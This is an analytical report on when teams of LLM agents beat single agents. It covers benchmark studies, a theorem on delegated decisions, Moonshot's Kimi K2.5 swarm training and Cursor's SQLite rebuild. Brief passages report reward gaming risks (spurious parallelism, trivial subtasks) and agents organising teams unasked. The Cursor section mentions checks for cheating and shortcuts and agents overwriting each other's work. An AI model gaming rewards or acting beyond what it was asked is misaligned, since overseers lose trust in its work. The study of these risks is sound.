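On the finance tasks, a centralised team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. The work divides well, since one agent can read regulatory news while a second goes through company filings and a third looks at operations. On PlanCraft, every kind of team did worse than one agent, and even the best, the hybrid, did 39.1% worse. Over all tasks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%. The small differences in the last two rows mean little, because each combination there covers only 20 tasks.

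The teams probably used more tokens than the single agent, despite the matched limits. Kim and colleagues report overall success rates of 46.6% for the single agent and 46.3% for the centralised team, but 67.7 and 21.5 successes per 1,000 tokens. If both had used the same number of tokens, the second pair of figures would be about as close as the first. If the teams did use more, their losses on PlanCraft are stronger evidence against teams than they look, and their gain on finance is weaker evidence in favour.

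### Why planning suffers most

In PlanCraft, an agent makes an item by moving materials around a crafting grid. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns: it looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. The first two jobs were pointless, because looking up the recipe took no effort and every agent could already see the inventory, but the team still spent tokens assigning them and reporting back.

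A better division of labour would not have helped much, because the steps depend on each other. If s is the state of the inventory and grid, and a is an action, then

next state = f(s, a),

and the right next action depends on that next state. Suppose two agents plan from the same inventory and the first uses up the planks. The second agent's plan for a table no longer works. It could have waited for the first agent to finish, but then it would have saved no time. This is sequential dependence, and the billing program has some of it too. An agent that repairs the date function has to rerun the tests before anyone knows which failures are left.

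One agent completed 57% of these tasks, so the models were capable of doing many of them. The experimenters had fixed each team's structure in advance, so a team could not decide to leave the whole job to one member. A better harness could remove this limit by giving the whole task to one agent, but that agent would then be working alone rather than as part of a swarm.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the success rate from 19 terms, among them the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents. Their best-known result comes from two of these terms. Together they give the effect of adding agents as

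0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where P is the single agent's success rate on the same tasks, in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero when P = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which they convert to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, more agents lower the predicted score. The idea is plausible, because an agent that usually succeeds leaves a team little to improve, and the team still has to pay for its messages. The rule also fitted 94% of the 16 combinations of model and task set that they checked on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

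People have trusted the exact number much more than they should. The 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Putting the ends of that interval into the formula moves the threshold from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

A more serious problem with the −0.236 is that the 260 results come from only six sets of tasks, and results from the same set are not independent. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, they could no longer treat that term as confirmed. They still call saturation their most robust finding, but the p-value they cite for it, 0.004, belongs to a different term, the single agent's success rate by itself. That term's coefficient is positive, which mostly means that teams do better on tasks where a single agent also does well.

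Six sets are also too few to separate the difficulty of a task from its structure. Finance Agent is below the threshold and divides well, while PlanCraft is above it and hardly divides. Terminal-Bench is also below the threshold, but a central coordinator made its results worse. Anyone deciding whether to use a team would learn more from asking whether the parts of the task can be done separately than from checking the threshold.

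The regression explains 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to. A simpler version with only model ability, tools and agents explains 36%, so the coordination measurements add almost nothing. The full version is better at choosing between arrangements, and picked the best one for 87% of held-out combinations, though these came from task sets also used to fit it. On the first four task sets, coordination hurt performance more as the number of tools grew (a coefficient of −0.162), but with all six the coefficient is −0.033 and no longer significant.

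### What "17 times the errors" means

The study's most quoted figure is that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for agents with a central coordinator. The single agent already failed 53% of the time, so the first figure cannot mean 17 times as many wrong answers.

Kim and colleagues use two measures of error amplification. One compares failure rates:

task-level amplification = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate.

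Using the overall averages, this ratio is 0.630 / 0.534 = 1.18 for independent agents and 0.537 / 0.534 = 1.01 for a centralised team. The 17.2 and 4.4 come from the other measure, which uses the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. On this measure, decentralised teams scored 7.8 and hybrid teams 5.1.

So the large numbers measure wasted work. Each kind of team has a single number for all six task sets, so we cannot tell from them whether errors spread further in planning than in finance. The measure also did not predict success on its own in the regression. The independent agents had no way to compare answers, so the 17.2 figure does not apply to a system that makes ten attempts and runs tests to choose one.

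An orchestrator caught mistakes. Single agents forgot something they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams. Contradictions also became rarer. But teams added new failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, which affected 1.8% of cases in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones. Centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents overall, so the losses from coordination seem to have roughly cancelled out the gains from checking.

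Mixing models within a team did not reliably help. In a small trial of 13 mixed teams, the centralised ones scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model.

The study is less informative about large swarms. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, and a hybrid team took 44.3. Kim and colleagues extrapolate to about 157 turns for ten agents, and warn that on a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four leave each agent too few tokens for reasoning. Spread over 157 turns, 4,800 tokens would allow about 31 per turn, barely enough for a sentence. But the billing repair in the first section adds 100,000 tokens to the conversation, and a budget of that size leaves room for much more communication. Even within the study, teams running on Gemini 2.0 Flash kept improving up to seven agents.

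### When each agent has only part of the data

Agents in a large swarm often cannot all read everything. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, tested this directly by cutting the input of 30 computing tasks into equal pieces and giving one piece to each agent. The agents could exchange messages or share files, and all of them had to arrive at the answer for the whole input. The measure of interest is

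coordination cost = 1 − team's success rate / single agent's success rate,

where the single agent receives all the data at once. If one agent succeeds 80% of the time and a team 41%, the cost is 1 − 41/80, or 49%. The table gives the results for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B.

| Agents | Combining results (e.g. finding a maximum) | Passing results to neighbours (e.g. running totals) | Mixing all the data (e.g. sorting) |
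|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 31% | 49% |
| 10 | 33% | 70% | 85% |
| 50 | 46% | 80% | 100% |

Two agents already lose up to half of what one agent could do. At fifty agents, no team completed any of the hardest tasks.

Liu and colleagues read the logs to see where things went wrong. The agents often chose a sensible way to communicate. When they had to find a maximum, nearly all of them sent their results to one agent, which is close to the best possible arrangement. But in 37% of the analysed runs some agents answered too early. One of them had heard from 28 of the 100 agents and submitted 208, when the answer was 114. In 30% of runs the agents never agreed, and in 29% they had all the data and still miscalculated. (Some runs had more than one of these problems.)

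The early answers look like a design limit, since a harness could block submissions until every agent has reported. The miscalculations look more like a lack of capability. The gap between models also does, since under identical rules DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 36.9%, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B 8.2%.

*SILO-BENCH* scores the share of agents that reach the right answer. This is a harsher standard than most real work requires, since a swarm with an orchestrator needs only the orchestrator to get it right. The benchmark also does not equalise token use, so it measures how hard it is to work with scattered information, not whether a team is worth the tokens it uses.

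### Reasoning without tools

Tran and Kiela (2026), at Stanford, tested a simpler case in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They asked questions that require linking several facts and limited the number of thinking tokens, which a model spends on reasoning before it answers. They did not count prompt tokens, which favors teams because a team may send the same question to several agents.

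They tested Qwen3-30B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The table shows accuracy averaged over all four models and both question sets for a single agent and two of the five team designs. In the sequential team, a planner breaks the question into steps and each worker passes its result to the next. In the debate, two agents answer separately and then criticise each other.

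| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

A limit of 100 tokens leaves almost no room for reasoning, so the first row is not very informative. From 500 tokens up, the single agent has the highest average, but its lead over debate shrinks to less than a percentage point. Despite the paper's title, the fairest reading for large budgets is that debate gained nothing on average, not that it did harm.

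The models also didn't have to use all the tokens they were allowed. On the harder questions, with a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash working alone averaged between 217 and 286 tokens of visible reasoning, depending on whether its answers were right. The sequential team wrote about twice as much and still scored lower. Tran and Kiela could often raise a single Gemini agent's score just by asking it to list and weigh possible readings of the question before answering, so some of what a team adds may be longer thinking.

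One exception came with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested. At a limit of 5,000 tokens, a debate reached 47.0% on the harder question set, while the single agent reached 41.9%, or 45.5% with the prompt for longer thinking. The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that teams benefited more with weaker models, but the debate results suggest the opposite.

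The single agent and the team also failed on some different questions. Out of 1,175 questions put to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent got 389 right (33%) and the sequential team 337, but at least one of them was right on 461 (39%). Reaching 39% would require knowing which answer to trust when the two disagreed.

### The theorem on delegated decisions

There is a mathematical argument that a team should never win on equal terms. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, treat a team as a network of decision-makers. All of the agents draw on the same evidence B, they pass messages along the network, and the last one takes an action A. The right answer is Y, and a loss function ℓ(A, Y) states how bad each action is for each answer. Let V(B) be the lowest expected loss that any decision rule can achieve from the evidence B. Then, if no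 agent learns anything beyond B,

E[ℓ(A, Y)] ≥ V(B)

for every possible network. The left side is the team's expected loss, so no team can do better than one ideal decision-maker who sees all the evidence.

The proof is that a network of planners, critics and reviewers, however large, is a single rule for turning B into an action. V(B) is by definition the best that any such rule can do.

Tran and Kiela make the same point with the data processing inequality from information theory. If the message M is produced from the context C alone, then

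I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the text it summarises.

Ao and colleagues also calculate how much accuracy is lost when a message leaves out some of the evidence. Suppose an agent sends "it's probably the date function" in two equally common situations. Its evidence supports a probability of 90% in one and 50% in the other. The reader cannot tell them apart and can at best conclude 70%, which is 0.2 away from the probability the evidence supports in each situation. Under the Brier score, which penalises the squared error of a probability, the expected penalty is 0.17 with the full evidence and 0.21 with only the message, a difference of 0.04, or 0.2 squared.

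The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- No agent obtains new information. Ao and colleagues count a tool's output, a database lookup or a test result as new.
- Any randomness in the agents' choices carries no information about the answer beyond the evidence.
- The network is finite and has no loops. A debate with a fixed number of rounds still fits, if each round counts as a new set of decision-makers.
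- The single decision-maker is ideal, meaning that it draws every conclusion the evidence supports.

The theorem depends mostly on the last assumption. The correct repair to the billing program more or less follows from its code and specification, so an ideal decision-maker would write it down at once. A real model needs thousands of tokens to find it and may fail. The theorem sets the same upper limit on how well a team or a single LLM can do, but it doesn't show which does better. A team could beat a single LLM by reasoning better from the same evidence, and both could still fall far short of the ideal. Ao and colleagues accept that more computation on the same evidence can help.

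Still, the first assumption gives a useful test for each agent one might add, which is whether it would have evidence the others lack. A reviewer that runs the patch on last month's invoices gets evidence the author didn't have, which it wouldn't get by only rereading the patch.

### The case for separate contexts

The best argument for teams is that real models use long contexts badly. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, describes web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% on short tasks to below 10% when the same task came in a longer history. The necessary information was still in the context window, but the agents lost track of their goal and repeated themselves. If a single agent effectively works from a damaged version of its context, the inequality above no longer rules out a team doing better, because a message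 written from the intact text may contain more of the relevant information than the damaged text does.

Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the text, using Qwen3-30B with a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens. The single agent did better when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the sequential team was clearly better at 70%. Masking tokens gave a similar result. When they deleted tokens, the single agent kept a small lead even at the heaviest level.

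They also added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, and the single agent stayed ahead throughout. This result matters most for coding agents, because their contexts fill up with old logs and search results rather than random words. The experiment shows that a team can win when a single agent has trouble reading its context, but it gives little reason to expect a team to win when the context contains only ordinary clutter. The experiment did not test very long inputs.

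*SILO-BENCH* comes closer to testing the effect of length, because the total amount of data grew with the team. On the easiest tasks, the single agent's success rate fell from 96.7% with the data for a team of two to 20% with the data for a team of a hundred, which was fifty times as much. The team of a hundred scored only 10%, so separate contexts were not enough to fix the problem. Each agent had less to read, but the agents then had to put the answer together from messages, and they were worse at that than the single agent was at reading all the data.

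### Would newer models do better?

The newest models that Kim and colleagues name are from 2025, as are most of the models in the other two experiments. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released much stronger ones. Tran and Kiela ran several Gemini versions without a thinking limit and found that single agents and sequential teams improved together, with the single agent usually slightly ahead. Kim and colleagues applied their regression to newer models on BrowseComp-Plus and predicted team scores to within about six percentage points on average. Both checks suggest that better models alone do not reverse the result, but each covers only one set of tasks. Tran and Kiela's check also covers only the sequential team, which was the weaker of the two designs in the table above.

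Better training for teamwork could matter more. All three experiments used models as released, and the experimenters chose the team structures or communication rules. Noam Brown's remark that messages disrupted earlier reasoning models may well apply to some of these models. A model that has learned when to split a task could leave PlanCraft to one agent and divide the finance work among several.

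The experiments also score answers but not speed. A team that is no more accurate than one agent may still be worth using if it finishes sooner. In the Microsoft and Berkeley experiment, a team completed a task that the solo agent never finished.

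## Training a model to divide its own work

In those experiments, people decided how each team would work. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained a model to decide whether to split a task, how many agents to start and what to give each one. In August 2025, Epoch AI wrote that it would not be surprised if AI companies announced such models within a year or two. Moonshot released its model, Kimi K2.5, five months later, with open weights and a mode called Agent Swarm. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), is one of the few public accounts of how a company trained a model to run a swarm.

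### Learning from a score

Moonshot used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. The model attempts a task several times, and a program or another model gives each attempt a number, the reward. The training software then adjusts the weights to make the choices in the better attempts more likely. For K2.5, the size and direction of the push depend on

reward − average reward of all attempts at the same task.

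If one attempt in four succeeds and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25. Training pushes the model towards the successful attempt with a strength of 0.75 and away from each failure with a strength of 0.25. Nobody has to write a good solution for the model to copy, but the model can learn only from what it tries.

The orchestrator in Agent Swarm has the usual tools for searching, browsing and running code. It also has a tool that creates a type of subagent, with a name and standing instructions for its role, and another that gives a named subagent a task. It can start several subagents at once, and each returns a single message when it finishes. The subagents start fresh rather than as forks of the orchestrator, because they see only their instructions and their task. Neither tool lets them message each other.

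This training updates only the orchestrator's weights. The subagents run on frozen snapshots of the model saved earlier in training. To save computation, Moonshot started with small models as subagents and later moved to larger ones.

### Which agent earned the reward

Moonshot froze the subagents because of credit assignment, the problem of determining which decisions led to a result. Suppose an orchestrator sends ten subagents to look up the revenue of ten companies. One returns a wrong figure, but the orchestrator notices and corrects it, so the final answer earns the full reward. If all eleven agents were learning from that reward, training would reinforce the careless search along with the correction. On another attempt the orchestrator might miss the error, and training would then discourage nine good searches. Such mistakes average out over enough attempts, but each attempt with eleven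 agents takes a lot of compute.

Because the subagents are frozen, training adjusts only the orchestrator's choices. The subagents' reports are inputs that the orchestrator reads and responds to, like search results. Freezing also keeps the training stable, because if the subagents were changing too, the orchestrator would learn to write briefs for agents that behaved differently a few days later.

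The disadvantage is that this stage doesn't teach the subagents to work as a team, for example by flagging a doubtful figure or reporting a finding that another subagent needs. The orchestrator also still receives a single reward for many decisions, so it can be rewarded for dividing the work badly if the final summary is good.

*E³-Orch* (2026) addresses this remaining problem more directly. Its method also trains only the orchestrator, but it branches a run at the orchestrator's decisions and compares the alternatives. In the billing example, two branches could start from the same diagnosis, with one dividing the work by failing test and the other by suspected function. If the second branch does better, the most likely reason is how it divided the work. The method also rewards low execution cost.

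### Falling back on working alone

The other difficulty is one that Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which an orchestrator that is free to start subagents does everything itself.

Suppose that early in training the model succeeds 60% of the time alone and 50% of the time when it splits the task, because it still writes poor briefs. Training then favours working alone, so the model splits tasks less often and gets less practice at splitting them. It may never learn to divide tasks well, even if doing so would raise its success rate to 75%.

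Moonshot's remedy was to pay for splitting at first. The reward has three terms:

reward = w₁ × (subagents started) + w₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the result).

If the first term adds 0.2 whenever the model splits the task, clumsy splitting earns 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 on average, more than the 0.6 for working alone, so the model keeps practising. But the orchestrator could also collect this bonus by starting dozens of subagents with nothing useful to do, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The second term counters this by rewarding subtasks that the subagents complete.

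Even that term could reward trivial subtasks, since these are the easiest to finish. Moonshot gradually reduced w₁ and w₂ to zero, so by the end only the quality of the result counted. In the example, splitting would now have to earn its 75% without the extra rewards. The model should go back to working alone on any kind of task where splitting still succeeded only half the time.

It is harder to tell whether K2.5 learned that restraint. Moonshot built the training tasks to be difficult for a single agent within its step limit. They included searches across many independent sources, analysis of long documents and large batches of downloads. The prompts did not tell the model to use subagents, but using them was the right choice on most of these tasks. Moonshot reports that accuracy and the degree of parallelism both rose during training. It gives no results for tasks like PlanCraft, where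 the best decision is usually not to split the work.

### Counting the longest path

Moonshot also changed how it counted effort. If a training run limits the total number of steps, ten subagents use up the limit ten times as fast as one, and there is no reason to prefer them. Moonshot instead limited **critical steps**, the number of steps that have to happen one after another. A run consists of stages, and in each stage the orchestrator acts and may start a group of subagents:

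critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent).

Suppose the task is to make a table of 52 companies, and looking up each company takes one step. The orchestrator needs one step to get the list, one to start any subagents and one to put the table together.

| Division of the work | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 1 + 52 + 1 = 54 | 54 |
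| Three subagents take 10, 12 and 30 companies | 1 + (1 + 30) + 1 = 33 | 55 |
| Three subagents take 17, 17 and 18 companies | 1 + (1 + 18) + 1 = 21 | 55 |
| 52 subagents take one company each | 1 + (1 + 1) + 1 = 4 | 55 |

With a limit of 40 critical steps, the single agent fails and all three teams finish. An even split of the work also beats an uneven one, because the team waits for its slowest member. Kimi's launch post says the purpose of limiting critical steps was to make working in sequence impractical.

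The measure doesn't capture waste, however. If two subagents looked up every company, the last row would still show 4 critical steps, but the total would rise to 107. None of the three reward terms penalizes that extra work either. Moonshot did reward shorter outputs elsewhere in K2.5's training, but an orchestrator trained mainly on critical steps has learned to save the user time, which doesn't necessarily save money.

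### What the swarm gained

Moonshot compared the swarm with the same model working alone and with the strongest rival it had scores for. It used BrowseComp (locating hard-to-find facts on the web), WideSearch (collecting large tables of facts), and an in-house benchmark.

| Benchmark | K2.5 alone | K2.5 swarm | Best rival listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% | 77.9% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
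| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% | 76.2% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| In-house Swarm Bench | 41.6% | 58.3% | 45.8% (Claude Opus 4.5) |

The WideSearch figures are F1 scores, which fall when entries are missing or wrong. Moonshot designed the in-house tasks to suit a swarm, and they include reading more than 100 documents and writing texts of over 100,000 words.

The 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp is the most impressive result, but it is measured against a weak baseline. The baseline was a single agent that could not clear its context, and Moonshot counted any task that overflowed the context window as a failure. Moonshot also ran a single agent that discards its history whenever the history exceeds a set length, and that agent scored 74.9%. This crude rule recovers 14.3 of the 17.8 points, leaving the swarm 3.5 points ahead in a single run of the benchmark.

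This fits Moonshot's description of the swarm as a form of context management. Each subagent fills its own window with search results and passes on only what matters. Discarding everything is a much cruder way to make room because it also throws away useful findings, so it is surprising how close it comes to the swarm.

The two sides also had unequal budgets. On BrowseComp the orchestrator could take 15 steps and each subagent 100, so a team with ten subagents could take 1,015. Moonshot reports no comparison at an equal number of tokens. Kim and colleagues, who tried to match budgets, found that using a centralised team made almost no difference on the related BrowseComp-Plus. The gap between the two results may come from Moonshot's training, but the studies also differed in model, budget and handling of context.

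The time savings are more convincing. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given F1 score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent, and its advantage grew with the target score. As the target rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time rose from about 1.8 to more than 7 units, while the swarm's rose from about 0.6 to 1.6. Kimi's post describes the same range as a reduction in critical steps. That is not quite the same as clock time, because a step can take a second or several minutes. The post also claims an 80% cut in running time from internal tests. This may be the same result rounded, since a 4.5-fold speed-up cuts running time by 78%.

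The parallel exponent λ implied by a speed-up of 4.5 depends on how many agents produced it, which Moonshot does not report for these runs. With ten agents, λ would be log 4.5 / log 10 = 0.65, in the range Ord estimated for OpenAI's swarms. With a hundred, the most that K2.5 can start, it would be 0.33.

One of Moonshot's demonstrations also shows how much written instructions can still matter. K2.5 had to make a web page from 24 hours of computer game video, split into 32 files. It started 32 subagents, one per file, and later nine more to extract short clips. K2.5 chose the number of agents and wrote their briefs, but it did not get the idea of splitting the work from training alone. Its published reasoning refers to a project instruction file that called for parallel subagents on large videos. In the benchmark runs, the description of the tool for assigning tasks likewise recommends launching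 several agents at once whenever possible.

In all these tasks, the subagents mostly gather or produce separate pieces, as they did in Claude Research, where this made the job easier. Moonshot reports no swarm score for repairing software, where one agent's change can break another's. The training taught K2.5 to divide work and combine reports, but there is little evidence about communication between workers, which had no channel for it.

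### Later Kimi models

Kimi K2.6 raised the limits from 100 subagents and 1,500 steps to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. According to the news site Claw Times, its swarm scored 86.3% on BrowseComp, up from 78.4%. K2.6 and its predecessor are about the same size, roughly a trillion parameters with 32 billion active at a time, so size does not explain the gain. But K2.6 may also have become better at searching on its own, so the swarm score alone does not show how much of the gain came from better teamwork.

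*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of this kind of training, treats K2.6 as evidence of larger deployments but not as new evidence about training. It also notes that Moonshot has not published the full algorithm even for K2.5, which makes the result harder for other researchers to reproduce. Kimi (2026) gives the size of the newer Kimi K3 as 2.8 trillion parameters, so a higher swarm score from K3 could come from its larger size alone.

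### OpenAI's agents that talk to each other

OpenAI has tried getting agents to work together as peers, which Moonshot left out. Its account comes from interviews with Noam Brown, which lack the detail of Moonshot's report.

In June 2025, Brown compared current AIs to cavemen because they worked in isolation and had not built anything like a civilisation. He thought most research on multi-agent systems relied on too much handholding to scale. OpenAI has since begun training some of its models alongside other agents. Understanding AI reported that Brown called multi-agent behaviour very difficult to train.

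On the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, he gave the explanation mentioned in the first section, that messages disrupted earlier models because those models had learned to reason alone. This is plausible given how reinforcement learning works. A model that trains alone sees only its own reasoning and the results of its own tool calls, so it has never had to learn how to respond when a message from another agent arrives halfway through a calculation. It might follow the message as an instruction, ignore it or lose track of its own argument, and training has not rewarded any of these responses over the others.

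Moonshot's design largely avoids the problem. A K2.5 subagent receives no messages while it works, and the orchestrator receives reports as ordinary tool results, which it can already use. This makes training easier, but a subagent that discovers something halfway through its work cannot tell the others. OpenAI's agents can, at least in principle. But if they all learn from a shared objective, OpenAI has to solve the credit assignment problem that Moonshot avoided by freezing its subagents, and it has not published its method.

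The newer models do seem to coordinate more readily. Understanding AI also recounts an incident that became public in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents organised themselves into teams without being asked. OpenAI had by then trained some of its models to pursue goals together, so the behaviour may have come from training.

Brown credits the improvement mainly to stronger models and put the multi-agent method's share in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result at less than a tenth. In the June 2025 interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he had similarly said that a base model needs a certain level of ability before extra thinking helps it. Coordination may have a similar threshold. An agent that can't tell which of its findings matters will not learn to report the right one, however often training rewards it for doing so.

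### Copies that read each other's tokens

A single model can also divide work within its own reasoning, without briefs or messages. *Hogwild! Inference* (2025) describes a system in which several copies of a model write at the same time and read each other's text as it appears.

Normally each conversation has its own key-value cache, and a new token's query is compared only with the keys in that cache. In *Hogwild!*, all the copies share one cache, so each copy's next token can draw on what the others wrote a moment earlier. If one copy writes that it will check the date function, another that was about to do so can switch to something else mid-sentence. The server also has to make the copies' separate texts look like parts of one document. Many LLMs encode a token's position as a rotation of its key and query, so the server can adjust the rotation without processing the text again.

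Sharing everything gives up one advantage of a team, which is that each member has less to read. If ten copies each write 10,000 tokens, each has 100,000 tokens to read, while ten separate subagents would have 10,000 each. Sharing everything also requires control of the server, so a customer who exchanges only text with a hosted model cannot add it.

*Hogwild!* used existing reasoning models with no extra training and prompted the copies to work out how to cooperate. The models could do this to some extent, which does not fit well with Brown's account of models that preferred to work alone. The form of communication may explain the difference, since a copy in *Hogwild!* can look at another copy's text when it is useful and never receives a message it has to answer. Other researchers have trained the skill directly. *Parallel-R1* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to think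 along several lines at once. *Pacing Branch Parallelism in LLM Serving* (2026), which concerns the servers that run such models, cites both papers.

### Better training or a better model

Serial collapse is the best evidence that training supplies a missing skill. The orchestrator had the tools, permission and computing power to start subagents, but it tended to work alone until Moonshot changed the reward. No harness setting would have fixed this. It was a design limit by the first section's definitions, because training had not prepared the model to divide its work.

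How much better the model became as a result is less clear, because most of the available comparisons change several things at once.

| Comparison | Same underlying model? | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| K2.5 early and late in swarm training | Yes | General practice at the training tasks |
| K2.5 alone and as a swarm | Yes | Tools, number of steps, separate contexts |
| K2.5's swarm and K2.6's | Same size, different training | Ability to work alone, number of subagents |
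| OpenAI's older and newer models | No | Almost everything |

The first two comparisons rule out a stronger base model as the explanation, but neither isolates the effect of coordination. K2.5 may have improved during training partly because it became better at long chains of tool calls. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about LLMs, took Moonshot's claim to mean that K2.5 had become better at these chains and had also been trained to break up tasks.

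Separating the two would take two versions of one model, with the same amount of reinforcement learning. One would practise with subagents and the other alone, and each would then work both alone and as a team, with the same number of tokens. If T is a team's score and A the score of one agent, then

effect of coordination training = (T − A with it) − (T − A without it).

For K2.5 on BrowseComp, Moonshot reports only the first bracket, the trained model's gain from using subagents (78.4 − 74.9 = 3.5 points), and did not match token use between the two runs. The training added 7 points to accuracy if a version that had practised alone would have scored 3.5 points lower with subagents than without them, and nothing if that version would also have gained 3.5 points.

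## Cursor's two swarms rebuilding SQLite

Moonshot changed a model's weights to make it better at running a swarm. In July 2026 Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, instead left the models unchanged and rewrote the harness. It used both the old and new versions of the harness to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust. The main account is Cursor's own, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, by Lin.

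### A database from its manual

The agents worked from SQLite's 835-page manual. Cursor withheld the source code, the existing tests, the working program and internet access. It scored the new database by the share of queries it answered correctly in sqllogictest, a suite of millions of database queries with known answers. Cursor never told the agents about the suite. After each run, people also looked through the code for cheating and shortcuts.

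Both harnesses divide the agents into planners and workers. A planner splits a goal into pieces and hands them to workers or to further planners, but writes no code. A worker writes the code for one piece and does no planning. Code details therefore never fill the planner's context, and the worker's context holds little besides its own piece. Lin suspects that this separation of contexts does more than parallel work to help a swarm grow. Moonshot similarly views its swarm as a form of context management.

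Cursor had settled on these roles earlier in the year, while its agents were building a web browser. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a first version in which all agents were equals and reserved work through a shared file. They held locks on the file too long or forgot to release them, and 20 agents got about as much done as one to three. They also kept to small, safe changes, because no agent was responsible for the whole. Cursor then gave agents separate roles, which solved many of these problems. Since the older harness already had planners and workers, that division can't explain why the newer one did better in July.

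Cursor tried four combinations of planner and worker models. In two of them, a single model, either GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.5, filled both roles. In the other two, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 planned for workers running Composer 2.5, a cheaper model that Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

| Result | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Score after four hours, all mixes | 11–77% | 73–85% |
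| Grok 4.5 | Paused before two hours | 80% after four hours |
| Opus 4.8 with Composer 2.5, final | 97%, with 19,013 lines of engine code | 100%, with 4,645 lines |
| Fable 5 with Composer 2.5, final | 100%, with 64,305 lines | 100%, with 9,908 lines |

Every mix eventually passed the whole suite under the new harness. But the Fable 5 mix also passed it under the old harness, with a program more than six times as long, so the old harness did not make the task impossible.

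### One conflict for every commit

A commit is a set of changes that an agent saves to the project's shared history. A merge conflict arises when two agents start from the same version of a file and change the same lines, so the version-control software cannot determine which change to keep. Hall (2026) points out in *AI agent collisions* that programmers had this problem long before they had agents. Ordinary database software can retry a failed change at little cost, but Escriva notes in *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem* that an agent that has to redo its work spends minutes and dollars repeating its reasoning.

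With Grok 4.5, the old harness produced 68,000 commits in about two hours, roughly 70 times the pace of the new one. It also produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts, and the rate was still rising when Cursor paused the run. The new harness had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. In the old run, 1,173 agents worked on the most contested file and ran into 7,771 conflicts there, compared with 47 on the most contested file in the new run.

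Much of this drop in conflicts, which was at least 70-fold, came from the new harness making fewer commits rather than from avoiding collisions better. The old run had about one conflict per commit. At a seventieth of the pace, the new run would have made about 970 commits in two hours and 1,900 in four, so fewer than 1,000 conflicts is at most about one for every two commits. The true rate may be much lower, since Lin gives only an upper limit on conflicts.

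Lin thinks most of the old run's commits were busywork, and a simple model shows how that could happen. Suppose each commit breaks or overwrites enough to cause r further commits on average. One useful commit then leads to a total of

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r) commits,

as long as r is below 1. The total is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. If r reaches 1, the repairs never run out. In the browser project, Lin had deliberately accepted some collisions and broken code because other agents soon fixed them, and the error rate stayed small and steady. In this model, that policy works only while r stays well below 1. More agents in the same files would push it up.

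### How the agents got in each other's way

Sometimes two planners that did not know about each other built the same part in different ways. In the billing program, one might write a currency converter for invoices while another writes one for refunds that rounds differently. Lin calls this split-brain design. The old Grok run ended up with 54 packages of code, three of them for SQL, the database query language. The new run settled on nine packages early and never added another. To fix the problem, Cursor changed the planners' instructions to require them to make design decisions themselves instead of delegating them, and to avoid handing out two tasks that involve settling the same question.

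Other planners knew about each other and kept reversing each other's changes. They disagreed about what the program should look like, so better merging software would not have helped. The agents now record their decisions in shared design documents, and any code that depends on a decision includes a reference to the document. The Rust compiler, which translates source code into a program the machine can run and rejects code that does not fit together, checks these references. When two planners unknowingly contradict each other, a separate agent merges their documents, and the references show which code has to change.

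Workers were bad at resolving merge conflicts. To do it well, a worker has to stop and understand what the other agent was trying to do, but workers overwrote the other agent's change or abandoned their own. The new harness has a neutral agent combine the two changes. Cursor had tried something similar in the browser project, an integrator that checked and merged everything, but removed it because hundreds of workers were left waiting for it. The neutral agent handles only conflicts, which probably keeps it from becoming the same kind of bottleneck.

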